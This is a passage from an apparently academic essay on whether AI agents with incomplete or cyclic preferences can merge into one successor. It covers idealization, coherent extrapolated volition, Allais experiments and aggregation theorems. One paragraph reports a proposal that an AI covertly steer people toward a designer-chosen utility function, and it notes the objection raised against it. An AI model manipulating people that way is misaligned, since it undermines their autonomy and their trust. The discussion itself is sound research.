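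A defender of completion could propose a weaker choice test, requiring only that the agent never do anything it would previously have ruled out. The completed Beta passes because it was always free to choose the improved Q, but Gamma fails when someone offers it z and x.

But a series of permissible choices can show that something has changed. A parent with two children and one concert ticket may give the ticket to either child. If the same child gets every ticket for ten years, we would conclude that the parent favours that child. Beta might likewise sometimes choose forests and sometimes cities because it cares about both. The ranking test would miss this too, because it treats a list of preferences as a full account of what the agent values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects the similar assumption that preferences are the basic material of human values.

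### What the agent would want on reflection

The endorsement test lets the agent decide whether the coherent version is still what it values. Some philosophers base a theory of value, called idealizing subjectivism, on a similar idea. It holds that something is valuable for an agent if, and because, the agent would value it under ideal conditions. These usually include knowing all the relevant facts, thinking clearly and having no contradictory attitudes. The word "because" means that the attitudes the agent would have under these conditions make things valuable for it, rather than reveal what was already valuable.

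The theory explains how people can be wrong about what they want. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone wants to drink from a glass because they think it contains gin, but it contains petrol. They wouldn't want to drink it if they knew.

This sort of mistake is fairly easy to remove when an agent has a fixed goal. If a paperclip maximizer buys a staple factory by mistake, we can correct its belief about the factory and check that it still wants paperclips afterwards. But Beta has no exchange rate before idealization, so whatever rate the process produces becomes Beta's, and we have nothing to check it against. Idealization is therefore less reliable for Beta than for an agent with a fixed goal, even though Beta needs it more.

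The result also depends on which procedure counts as ideal. Knowing every fact about forests and cities won't determine how many cities a forest is worth to Beta if its hesitation was never about the facts. The order in which Beta learns the facts might also matter. It could settle on t = 0.7 if it studied forests first, and on t = 0.3 if it studied cities first.

We could choose the procedure based on Beta's present views about how to reflect, but Beta may be as torn about that as it is about forests and cities. Using them would also give those views more authority than its other values. If Gamma wants to be consistent, for example, it isn't clear why that desire should automatically take priority over its preference for z over x.

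Or we could use the procedure that an ideal Beta would choose. That is circular, like using the best voting system to vote on which voting system is best. Requiring the resulting agent to approve of the procedure doesn't help much, since brainwashing that makes a person love paperclips may also make them grateful for the brainwashing.

In the merger with Alpha, for example, Beta's new function ranks Q first if the negotiator's choice of t leads to Q, and R first if it leads to R, so Beta can look back and approve in either case.

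At t = 0.5, Beta gets P and would wish the negotiator had written 0.2 or 0.8 in the contract. But it might still think 0.5 was the right exchange rate, and regret only how the rate affected its bargaining position. When we ask whether an agent endorses its utility function, we therefore have to separate its opinion of the values from its opinion of the deal.

### Several ideal Betas

If different procedures lead to different values, an agent has many possible ideal selves. In 1995, the philosopher Connie Rosati questioned whether a single point of view could take in all the lives a person might lead. Someone who loves nature might become a park ranger or a saboteur who blows up power stations. Fully informed versions of this person might be repelled by each other's lives, although both started with the same love of nature.

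The ideal selves could vote. If Beta's ideal selves are spread evenly between t = 0.2 and t = 0.8, half vote for Q, half vote for R and none vote for P. Averaging their exchange rates instead would repeat the problem with Beta's internal committee by selecting P, which none of them would have voted for.

Alternatively, the actual Beta could choose which of its ideal selves to trust. This keeps the decision with the agent whose values are at stake. But it relies on the very judgement that idealization was supposed to correct, and it leaves Beta as free as before to pick t strategically.

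A defender of idealization could hope that most reasonable procedures give similar results, or rely only on what the ideal selves agree on. For example, every Beta with t between 0.2 and 0.8 ranks P last, so we can conclude that P is bad for Beta without choosing a t. Some of these Betas might still accept P to get a deal with Alpha. We can't use this method to choose between Q and R.

### When the extrapolation gives no clear answer

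In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. He expects problems with this extrapolation and describes three ways to measure them.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person is muddled about wanting a banana tomorrow if they wouldn't want it once they had it, but would complain if they didn't get it. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that the person will want the banana and nobody can work out whether they will. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. It ranges from short, where they would readily agree with the result, to long, where they would find it incomprehensible.

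Gamma's cycle is a case of muddle, but Beta's gap is harder to classify. If Beta would eventually settle on an exchange rate of either 0.3 or 0.7, depending on which book it read first, its values have a wide spread. If it would never settle on a rate, we could predict its indecision perfectly, so the gap would involve neither spread nor contradiction.

Yudkowsky writes that when there is too much muddle and spread, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it shuts down safely. If humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI should keep the options open. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. On that principle, an AI acting for Beta could object to P, which ranks last at every possible exchange rate, without steering towards Q or R.

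A negotiator who followed this advice would refuse to choose a t for Beta. But Yudkowsky also gives muddled wishes less influence. He suggests that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%, and that opposition should count for less if it is muddled. In a merger, this would reduce Gamma's influence because of its cycle, even if Gamma cared as much about the outcome as its partner did. Yudkowsky was designing a way to combine the wishes of one species, not a treaty between rivals. He also called the three measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

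### Choices the designer has to make

Other researchers construct an answer. *Full toy model for preference learning* takes a simple agent with contradictory and underdefined preferences and captures them all, including the agent's preferences about its own preferences, in a single utility function. The method comes from a larger research project on human values.

The designers start with partial preferences, which are judgements between two situations that differ in only one respect, such as wanting to be rich rather than poor. They weight each one by its intensity, extend it to cover every possible situation, and combine the results. Preferences about preferences can change the weights, so if a person wishes they were more generous, their generous preferences count for more.

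The project aims for a utility function because an agent that modifies itself is more likely to keep one than a set of conflicting preferences. If people's values will become fixed anyway, its proponents would rather start with an adequate function than let the values drift until they happen to become stable.

The designers have to make many choices, including how to combine the preferences. Suppose someone scores two futures out of ten for beauty and safety, giving the first 10 and 2 and the second 5 and 5. Adding the scores favours the first future by 12 to 10, while judging each future by its lower score favours the second by 5 to 2. The project uses addition for most preferences, but suggests something close to the lower score for preferences about what sort of person to be.

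Observing more of the agent's behaviour wouldn't remove the need for such choices. If Gamma takes z when it could have had x, it may be pursuing z successfully or pursuing x badly, and its behaviour is the same in both cases. The project's designers therefore choose to identify preferences with certain judgements in a person's mind, and openly call this an assumption.

So the method fails the arbitrariness test. Different designers would produce different functions, but the method's proponents hope all of them would be good enough. This is plausible for one person with an enormous future, because there would be room to satisfy most of what they care about. In a merger, small differences between functions can matter much more. Beta would be fairly content with Q or R, but a function that fits its rankings equally well can lead to P instead.

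The project's proponents don't expect people to welcome the result, because people tend to be contrary and may reject whatever an AI tells them their true preferences are. The proponents therefore consider letting an AI subtly steer people towards their function if the designers are confident that it is safe. One reader objected that people who discovered the steering would trust the AI less and rebel more. Steering would also ruin the endorsement test, because the agent's approval would no longer be independent evidence that the function was right.

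### Is there a consistent agent underneath?

A negotiator could avoid these problems if Gamma had consistent preferences all along and its cycle came only from mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester's method for recovering a person's true ranking from their choices relies on this assumption. Economists sometimes call the general approach preference purification. Critics object that it requires imagining a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a person who makes errors.

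Suppose a diner takes whichever is at the front of the counter, fruit or cake. If we gave this diner perfect attention, memory and self-control, they would realise that the position of the food influenced them, and they might decide to ignore it. But this wouldn't tell them whether they prefer fruit or cake, and they may have no preference between the two once the influence of position is removed.

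Defenders can reply that purification requires only the person's own view that some influences on their choices are mistakes, not an inner agent. If the diner had resolved to eat more fruit and took the cake without thinking, they can recognise the lapse themselves. This reply is convincing for conflicts that an agent regards as errors, but it doesn't cover other conflicts. Gamma, for example, might have good reasons for all three of its preferences.

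Another reply is to stop claiming to have discovered anything. In a discussion of the research project on human values, one participant argued that once designers have chosen how to model a person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the model against. Another participant suggested calling the result a good approximation to inconsistent preferences. I find this reply more candid, but it means the negotiator can't tell Gamma that the repaired function is what it really wanted.

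### Gaps that thinking might not close

Whether completing Beta's ranking misrepresents Beta depends partly on what a gap in the ranking is. On one view, a gap means the agent hasn't finished deliberating. Someone who can't choose between a job in a village and one in a city may form a clear preference after visiting both places. If all gaps are like this, further deliberation would give every agent a complete ranking, and the only risk in filling a gap early is that the negotiator gets the answer wrong.

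On the rival view, an agent can finish deliberating and still have a gap, because there is no correct exchange rate between the things it cares about. It is then reasonable to leave the conflict unresolved, just as it is reasonable to suspend judgement when the evidence is balanced. The agent could still act by choosing any option that comes first under at least one of the exchange rates it accepts. For Beta, that means Q or R but never P.

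A natural objection is that this makes important decisions arbitrary. Tossing a coin to choose between two careers seems frivolous, even if it's a sensible way to choose between two breakfast cereals. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks a life of such arbitrary choices would be a travesty of the human condition. A view that draws on her work holds that people should take an active part in deciding what to value instead of trying to find out what an ideal version of themselves would say. Someone who takes the village job can commit to village life and make it matter more to them.

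To help decide between the first two views, we could give an agent more time and information. If its range of acceptable exchange rates keeps shrinking, it hadn't finished working out its values. I assumed that Beta's range wouldn't shrink, so Beta has a lasting conflict in its values, and any single t makes it look more decided than it is. If commitment can change what an agent values, Beta could still make t = 0.8 its own by adopting it. The number wouldn't become Beta's own if a negotiator wrote it into a contract without asking Beta.

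### The Allais choices

Researchers have gathered some evidence about whether people want to be coherent. Much of the debate concerns a pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. In the usual version, someone first chooses between A and B, then between C and D:

| Option | 10% chance | 1% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
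| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. They take the certain million in the first choice, but in the second they accept a slightly smaller chance of winning for a much larger prize. This violates independence. The 89% column is the same for A and B, and the same for C and D, so it shouldn't affect either choice, and without it the two choices are identical.

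To see why no utility function fits, let nothing be worth 0, $5 million be worth 1 and $1 million be worth u. Choosing A over B requires

u > 0.10 + 0.89u

which means that u must be greater than 10/11, or about 0.91. Choosing D over C requires 0.10 > 0.11u, so u must be less than 10/11.

A person can become consistent by switching from D to C, the cautious repair, or from A to B, the bold one. Each reverses one preference, and both satisfy independence equally well. But they lead to different behaviour in other decisions. Given a choice between a certain $1 million and an 80% chance of $5 million, the cautious version must take the million, because u is above 0.91. The bold version will gamble if u is below 0.8. A successor that included this person's utility function would take more or fewer risks depending on which preference the person had given up.

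Some people might not want to give up either. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million could feel worse than ending up with nothing after an ordinary gamble. If that feeling matters to them, these are two different outcomes, and they have made no mistake. The two ways of staying at home differed for Maurice the reluctant mountaineer in the same way.

### Do people want to obey the axioms?

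The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility theory, wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" by reversing one of his own preferences. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented people with explicit arguments for the theory's axioms in 1974, violations persisted. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that a 2024 experiment by Humphrey and Kruse, which used Savage's arguments for independence, replicated this finding.

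Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a different method and got a result more favourable to the axioms. They count a violation as a mistake if the person wouldn't have made it knowing that it violated the axiom. This standard is a version of the endorsement test, and it doesn't assume a rational agent inside the person.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment had three stages. Participants first saw rules, explained with coloured circles instead of mathematics, and decided whether they wanted each rule to make choices for them. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who chose lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C. Whether they adopted a rule could affect their payment. Participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, designed to tempt them to break the rules. Finally, they saw any conflicts between their choices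 and the rules they had adopted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

There were six rules:

- Transitivity.
- Independence.
- Branch independence: replacing a part that two lotteries share with a different shared part doesn't change which one you choose.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if you choose a lottery from a set of three, you also choose it when one of the others is missing.
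- Stochastic dominance: you choose a lottery that gives you better odds of beating any given prize.
- Consistency: if you choose one lottery over another, you always will.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, to find out whether people would agree to anything an experimenter showed them. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C gets C rather than A.

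Participants adopted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposite rules about 10%. But those who had adopted a rule violated it about as often as those who hadn't. When they saw the conflict, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

The most common response was to treat the choice as a mistake, though it accounted for slightly less than half of the violations. The people who kept both pose a problem for a negotiator because they say they want consistency but won't give up the preferences that prevent it. In a shorter online experiment on independence, people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well they resist a tempting wrong answer, were more likely to make their choices consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck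 treat this result as only suggestive, but it doesn't fit the idea that the most reflective people are the most eager to revise their choices.

The 47% also combines results for six quite different rules. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one rule at a time and compared each rule with its opposite. This comparison matters because some people might resolve any conflict that an experimenter points out. People were reliably more willing to revise their choices to fit the standard rule only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence and the other three rules showed no robust difference. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though the effects were smaller.

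Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not notice violations of the more complicated rules, even when someone points them out. That could explain the result for independence, but it is less convincing for consistency, which only requires making the same choice again.

A utility function requires both transitivity and independence, and this evidence supports repairing violations of transitivity better than violations of independence. Many people seem to regard a cycle in their preferences as something to fix, but there is much less evidence that they want to rank gambles the way expected utility theory requires. The method of persuasion may also matter. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that the main experimental approaches all involve some sort of "education" or "preaching".

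We can't tell from these results whether people would endorse a completion. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment had to choose a lottery each time, and the design couldn't identify indifference, let alone distinguish it from a gap in their preferences. An agent like Beta would have chosen every time, and nobody would have known that some of its choices didn't reflect a preference.

Drawing conclusions about other agents is even harder. The participants were people choosing between small sums of money, and an AI's attitude to the axioms could depend on how its designers trained it. They might train it to approve of transitivity without training it to have a view about which of its preferences to change. Even a human who adopts the transitivity rule hasn't agreed to whichever change a negotiator chooses. Gamma could sincerely want to be consistent, accept that one of its three preferences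 has to change, and still object that the negotiator changed the wrong one.

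## Can agents merge without first settling their values?

Beta could object to every way we have found of choosing t on its behalf. Alpha and Beta might therefore prefer to leave t unchosen and build a successor that inherits Beta's gap. They could then merge without first deciding how many cities a forest is worth, though that decision might still have to be made later.

### A successor with a gap

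The successor can add Alpha's utility to Beta's and then apply Beta's rule, preferring one future to another only if it scores higher at every t from 0.2 to 0.8. We only have to check the two ends of the range. With equal merging weights, P scores 5.5 at both ends, Q rises from 3.8 at t = 0.2 to 6.2 at t = 0.8, and R falls from 6.2 to 3.8. No future beats another at both ends, so the successor can't rank any of them. The gap in Beta's ranking now includes P and Q, although Alpha firmly preferred P and Beta firmly preferred Q.

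The successor's preferences are still a weighted sum in a broader sense. McCarthy and colleagues prove a very general version of Harsanyi's theorem in which the parties' preferences may have gaps, and an option's value can be something like a pair of numbers rather than one number. If a finite number of parties merge and the successor respects everything they agree on, we can describe its preferences by adding up descriptions of theirs.

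This approach doesn't work directly for Gamma, because neither a single utility function nor a set of them can represent a cycle. A negotiator could turn Gamma's cycle into a gap, but only by deleting at least two of its three preferences.

### What unanimity requires

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed in 2015 that a successor allowed to have gaps might still have fewer than the parties did. They required the successor to like one option at least as much as another whenever every party does. Each function in the successor's set must then be a weighted sum of functions from the parties' sets, one from each party, but the successor doesn't have to use every combination. If two identical Betas merged, their successor could have only t = 0.5, although neither Beta had settled on that rate.

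In their 2026 paper on risk, Kurata and Nakamura add a dual condition that if no party likes one option at least as much as another, the successor mustn't either. The condition applies whether a party prefers the other option or can't compare the two, so it takes account of parties that have reserved judgement.

They prove that the dual condition holds exactly when, for every combination of the parties' functions, the successor's set contains some weighted sum of them. The theorem assumes that all the functions agree about at least one pair of outcomes. Under the dual condition, the negotiator can no longer discard an inconvenient t. If the two Betas' successor satisfies both conditions, it has the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8.

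However, the weights in these sums can be zero. A successor that copied Alpha would satisfy both conditions, because it would like one option at least as much as another exactly when Alpha does. The conditions protect Beta's gap if Beta has some influence, but they don't guarantee that Beta has any.

The dual condition is much more restrictive if the successor must have a single utility function. Beta can't rank a forest against half a city, or against two cities. If the forest comes with a tiny benefit to Alpha, neither party likes the cities at least as much, so the successor must prefer the forest. If the benefit comes with the cities instead, the successor must prefer the cities. This holds for both half a city and two cities, however small the benefit. The successor must therefore value a forest at exactly half a city and also at exactly two cities, which is possible only if forests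 and cities are worth nothing to it, making it a copy of Alpha.

I think this counts against applying the condition to complete successors, since it lets Alpha's weakest preference settle every question Beta left open. But it also means that an ordinary merger, with a single t and some weight for Beta, always overrides some of Beta's reserved judgements.

Allowing gaps in the successor's ranking also provides only a limited escape from Arrow's theorem. Suppose the successor ignores the strength of the parties' preferences and keeps only the comparisons they all share. This never produces a cycle or makes anyone a dictator. But Endriss and Grandi show that any rule that follows the parties whenever they all agree, and decides each pair of options separately, must work this way for some fixed group and ignore everyone else. If the successor's ranking must also always have an option at least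 as good as all the others, or one at least as bad, then one party must be a dictator, a result Endriss and Grandi credit to Pini and colleagues. Alpha and Beta share no comparisons among P, Q and R, so keeping only shared comparisons would leave their successor with no ranking of those options.

### When the parties also disagree about the facts

So far, Alpha and Beta have agreed about probabilities. If two parties disagree about both probabilities and values, they may have no good compromise even if both are coherent. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that the only coherent agents who keep every preference the two parties share can be the parties themselves. Their 1991 paper, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, finds that the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive even if the value of a prize can depend on the state of the world.

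In Critch and Russell's cake example, Alice and Bob would each rather bet the whole cake on its colour, which they value at 27, than split it, which they value at 20. A successor that weights them equally values the bet at 15, whatever probability it gives to each colour, because one of them will get the whole cake, worth 30, and the other will get nothing. It therefore splits the cake, against both their wishes. Unequal weights could make the successor choose the bet, but it would then violate some other preference they share, unless it ignored Alice or Bob altogether.

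Less definite beliefs can help here. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that if each party has a range of beliefs and the ranges overlap, a successor can respect unanimous preferences and give everyone some weight. Its own beliefs must then come from the overlap. Suppose Alice thinks the probability of red is between 40% and 90%, and Bob thinks it is between 10% and 60%. At 40%, the bet is worth only 12 to Alice, so she no longer prefers it to an even split, and the agreement that caused the trouble disappears.

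But this result depends on treating every belief in a range as equally plausible. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows degrees of plausibility. An agent likes option f at least as much as option g if, for every probability distribution p,

expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p

The number c(p) is zero for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones, so a far-fetched p can block a preference only if g does much better under it. Nakamura proves that the successor must ignore at least one party unless some distribution is most plausible for all of them. If Alice's most plausible figure for red is 51% and Bob's is 49%, the successor has to ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible. (Agents of this kind can violate transitivity,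 so they are less orderly than Beta.)

The dual condition causes even more problems when beliefs are incomplete. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. The status quo is worth 0 to each of them. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other. Both think the probability of the state that favours Ann is between 20% and 80%.

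Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform at 80%, and Bob expects to gain 10 at 20%. So neither likes the status quo at least as much as the reform across the whole range, and the dual condition forbids the successor from doing so. But a successor with equal weights values the reform at −20 in both states, so it should clearly keep the status quo.

Kurata and Nakamura call this *spurious unanimity*, because Ann and Bob reach the same judgement by using opposite ends of the range. Under the dual condition, a successor can give weight to several parties only if they all have the same single, exact belief. Otherwise, it has to adopt one party's values, even if the parties have identical ranges, as Ann and Bob do.

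Their remedy is to apply the dual condition only when the parties rank the outcomes at stake the same way. The successor can then give weight to everyone's values. But for every combination of one belief from each party, the successor must have some belief that is a weighted average of them.

Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in a good state and −70 in a bad one. Ann thinks the probability of the good state is 60% to 80%, and Bob thinks it is 20% to 30%. A successor with a single estimate of 50% satisfies the condition, because 50% is between any belief of Ann's and any belief of Bob's. If both had a range of 20% to 80%, the successor would need that whole range. So it can be easier to build a complete successor for parties who firmly disagree than for parties who share the same doubts.

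Neither of Kurata and Nakamura's papers covers a party with gaps in both its beliefs and its values. The two kinds of gap also differ in practice, because a successor that inherits a range of beliefs can look for evidence to narrow it, but it cannot learn from any evidence how many cities a forest is worth to Beta.

### Which results hold at every t?

The parties can first check whether t matters. *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) considers elections in which some voters haven't ranked all the candidates. A *possible winner* wins under at least one way of completing the ballots, and a *necessary winner* wins under all of them.

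P is the necessary winner when Alpha's merging weight is above the earlier threshold of about 55%. Below the other threshold, about 46%, only Q and R are possible winners. Between the two thresholds, all three futures are possible winners.

Konczak and Lang show that voters don't need to be asked anything more once the possible and necessary winners are the same. If Alpha's weight is 60%, for example, we can predict which of these three futures the successor will choose without knowing t. At equal weights, a rough answer is enough, because the successor chooses R if a forest is worth less than 0.6 of a city, Q if it is worth more than about 1.67 cities, and P in between.

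*Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) distinguishes winning outright from sharing first place. If we give Alpha's and Beta's utilities the same range, P shares first place with Beta's favourite at every t, so the tie-breaking rule determines which option is chosen.

Konczak and Lang also distinguish a voter who has a full ranking that we don't yet know from one who refuses to compare some candidates. They think trying every completion makes more sense for the first voter, since one of them is correct. Beta is like the second voter. Its possible winners show what a negotiator could impose by choosing t, but they aren't guesses about what Beta secretly wants.

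### Acting without a ranking

At equal weights, the successor still has three possible winners and has to do something. One option is to judge each future by its worst score, as in the cautious completion we applied to Beta earlier:

| Option | Worst score | Best score | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| Q | 3.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| R | 3.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Even lottery between Q and R | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |

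A cautious successor chooses P. The lottery scores 5 whatever t is, which beats the worst score of Q or R but does not beat P. The successor would choose the lottery only if Alpha's utility from P fell below 10.

The last column shows how far each option can fall short of the best available future at the same t. A successor that minimizes this shortfall also chooses P, while one that judges futures by their best score chooses Q or R.

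Caution disadvantages Beta, even though it applies the same test to every future. P has no forests or cities, so its score doesn't depend on t, and neither does Alpha's contribution to any score. Doubt about t therefore lowers the worst score only of the futures that Beta likes. Beta would have got Q if it had firmly settled on t = 0.8, but because it is undecided it gets P, as it did when a negotiator set t = 0.5. The parties kept the gap in the successor's values, but the cautious rule for acting has undone most of the benefit of keeping it.

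Kurata and Nakamura also discuss completing the successor's preferences after the merger, for example by using a cautious rule. They note that the completed preferences don't satisfy even the weaker dual condition, though they are compatible with it in a looser sense.

Having the successor stay where it is unless it clearly prefers to move would not always preserve Beta's veto. Suppose the successor starts in the future D from the earlier discussion of vetoes, which is worth 3 to each party. Beta on its own could refuse to exchange D for P. But Alpha's gain of 8 outweighs Beta's loss of 3, so the successor scores P at 5.5 and D at 3 for every t, and it would accept P.

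It would then never leave P, since neither Q nor R beats P at both ends of the range. If someone had offered Q first, it would have accepted Q and stayed there. Under this rule, whoever sets the order of the offers controls the outcome, so Alpha would want to make sure P came first.

### Waiting for Beta to decide

The parties could tell the successor not to choose among P, Q and R until Beta has settled t for itself. In the original example, this would mean waiting forever, because nothing will narrow Beta's range. But suppose Beta will eventually settle on a value, and that every t from 0.2 to 0.8 is equally likely. If waiting costs nothing, the expected utilities at equal merging weights are:

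| Policy | Alpha | Beta | Successor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose P now | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Wait, then use Beta's t | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

Waiting makes a great difference to the parties but hardly any to the successor. If the successor would lose more than about 0.2 units by waiting, perhaps because resources go to waste or a rival gets stronger, it will stop waiting and choose P. Beta therefore needs the contract to guarantee the delay, and Alpha has a reason to oppose this. The successor could reduce the loss by doing things that help at every t while it waits, such as building defences and collecting resources.

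Because the successor replaces both parties, they would also have to leave some part of Beta running to do the deciding, or give the successor a model of how Beta thinks. Whoever designs this process can influence t, for example by choosing whether it considers forests or cities first. A deadline after which the successor follows the cautious rule would also benefit Alpha, which would only have to keep Beta undecided until then.

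Beta can also manipulate the result. Konczak and Lang note that voters who have yet to declare their preferences can stop a candidate who isn't a necessary winner. Beta can likewise stop P by settling on any t below 0.375 or above 0.625. Asking Beta to declare t before it knew the options gave it less reason to exaggerate. If it decides after the merger, it may know exactly which values of t lead to P.

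A better contract might separate the question that divides the parties from the one that only Beta cares about. Suppose the successor tosses a fair coin on the day of the merger. If it lands heads, the successor brings about P. If it lands tails, Beta can take as long as it likes to choose between Q and R. Alpha expects 7.5 units of utility. If Beta's eventual t is again equally likely to be anywhere in the range, Beta expects 3.6. The average is 5.55, slightly less than the 5.7 from waiting and using Beta's t. But Beta has no reason to exaggerate, because t can no longer affect whether the successor brings about P.

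If Beta never settles on a rate, it can still pick Q or R. But the parties would have to bind the successor to this procedure, since an ordinary maximizer of expected utility has no reason to toss a coin between a better future and a worse one. The contract also relies on Alpha being indifferent between Q and R. If Alpha got 6 units from Q and 4 from R, it would again have a reason to influence how Beta decided.
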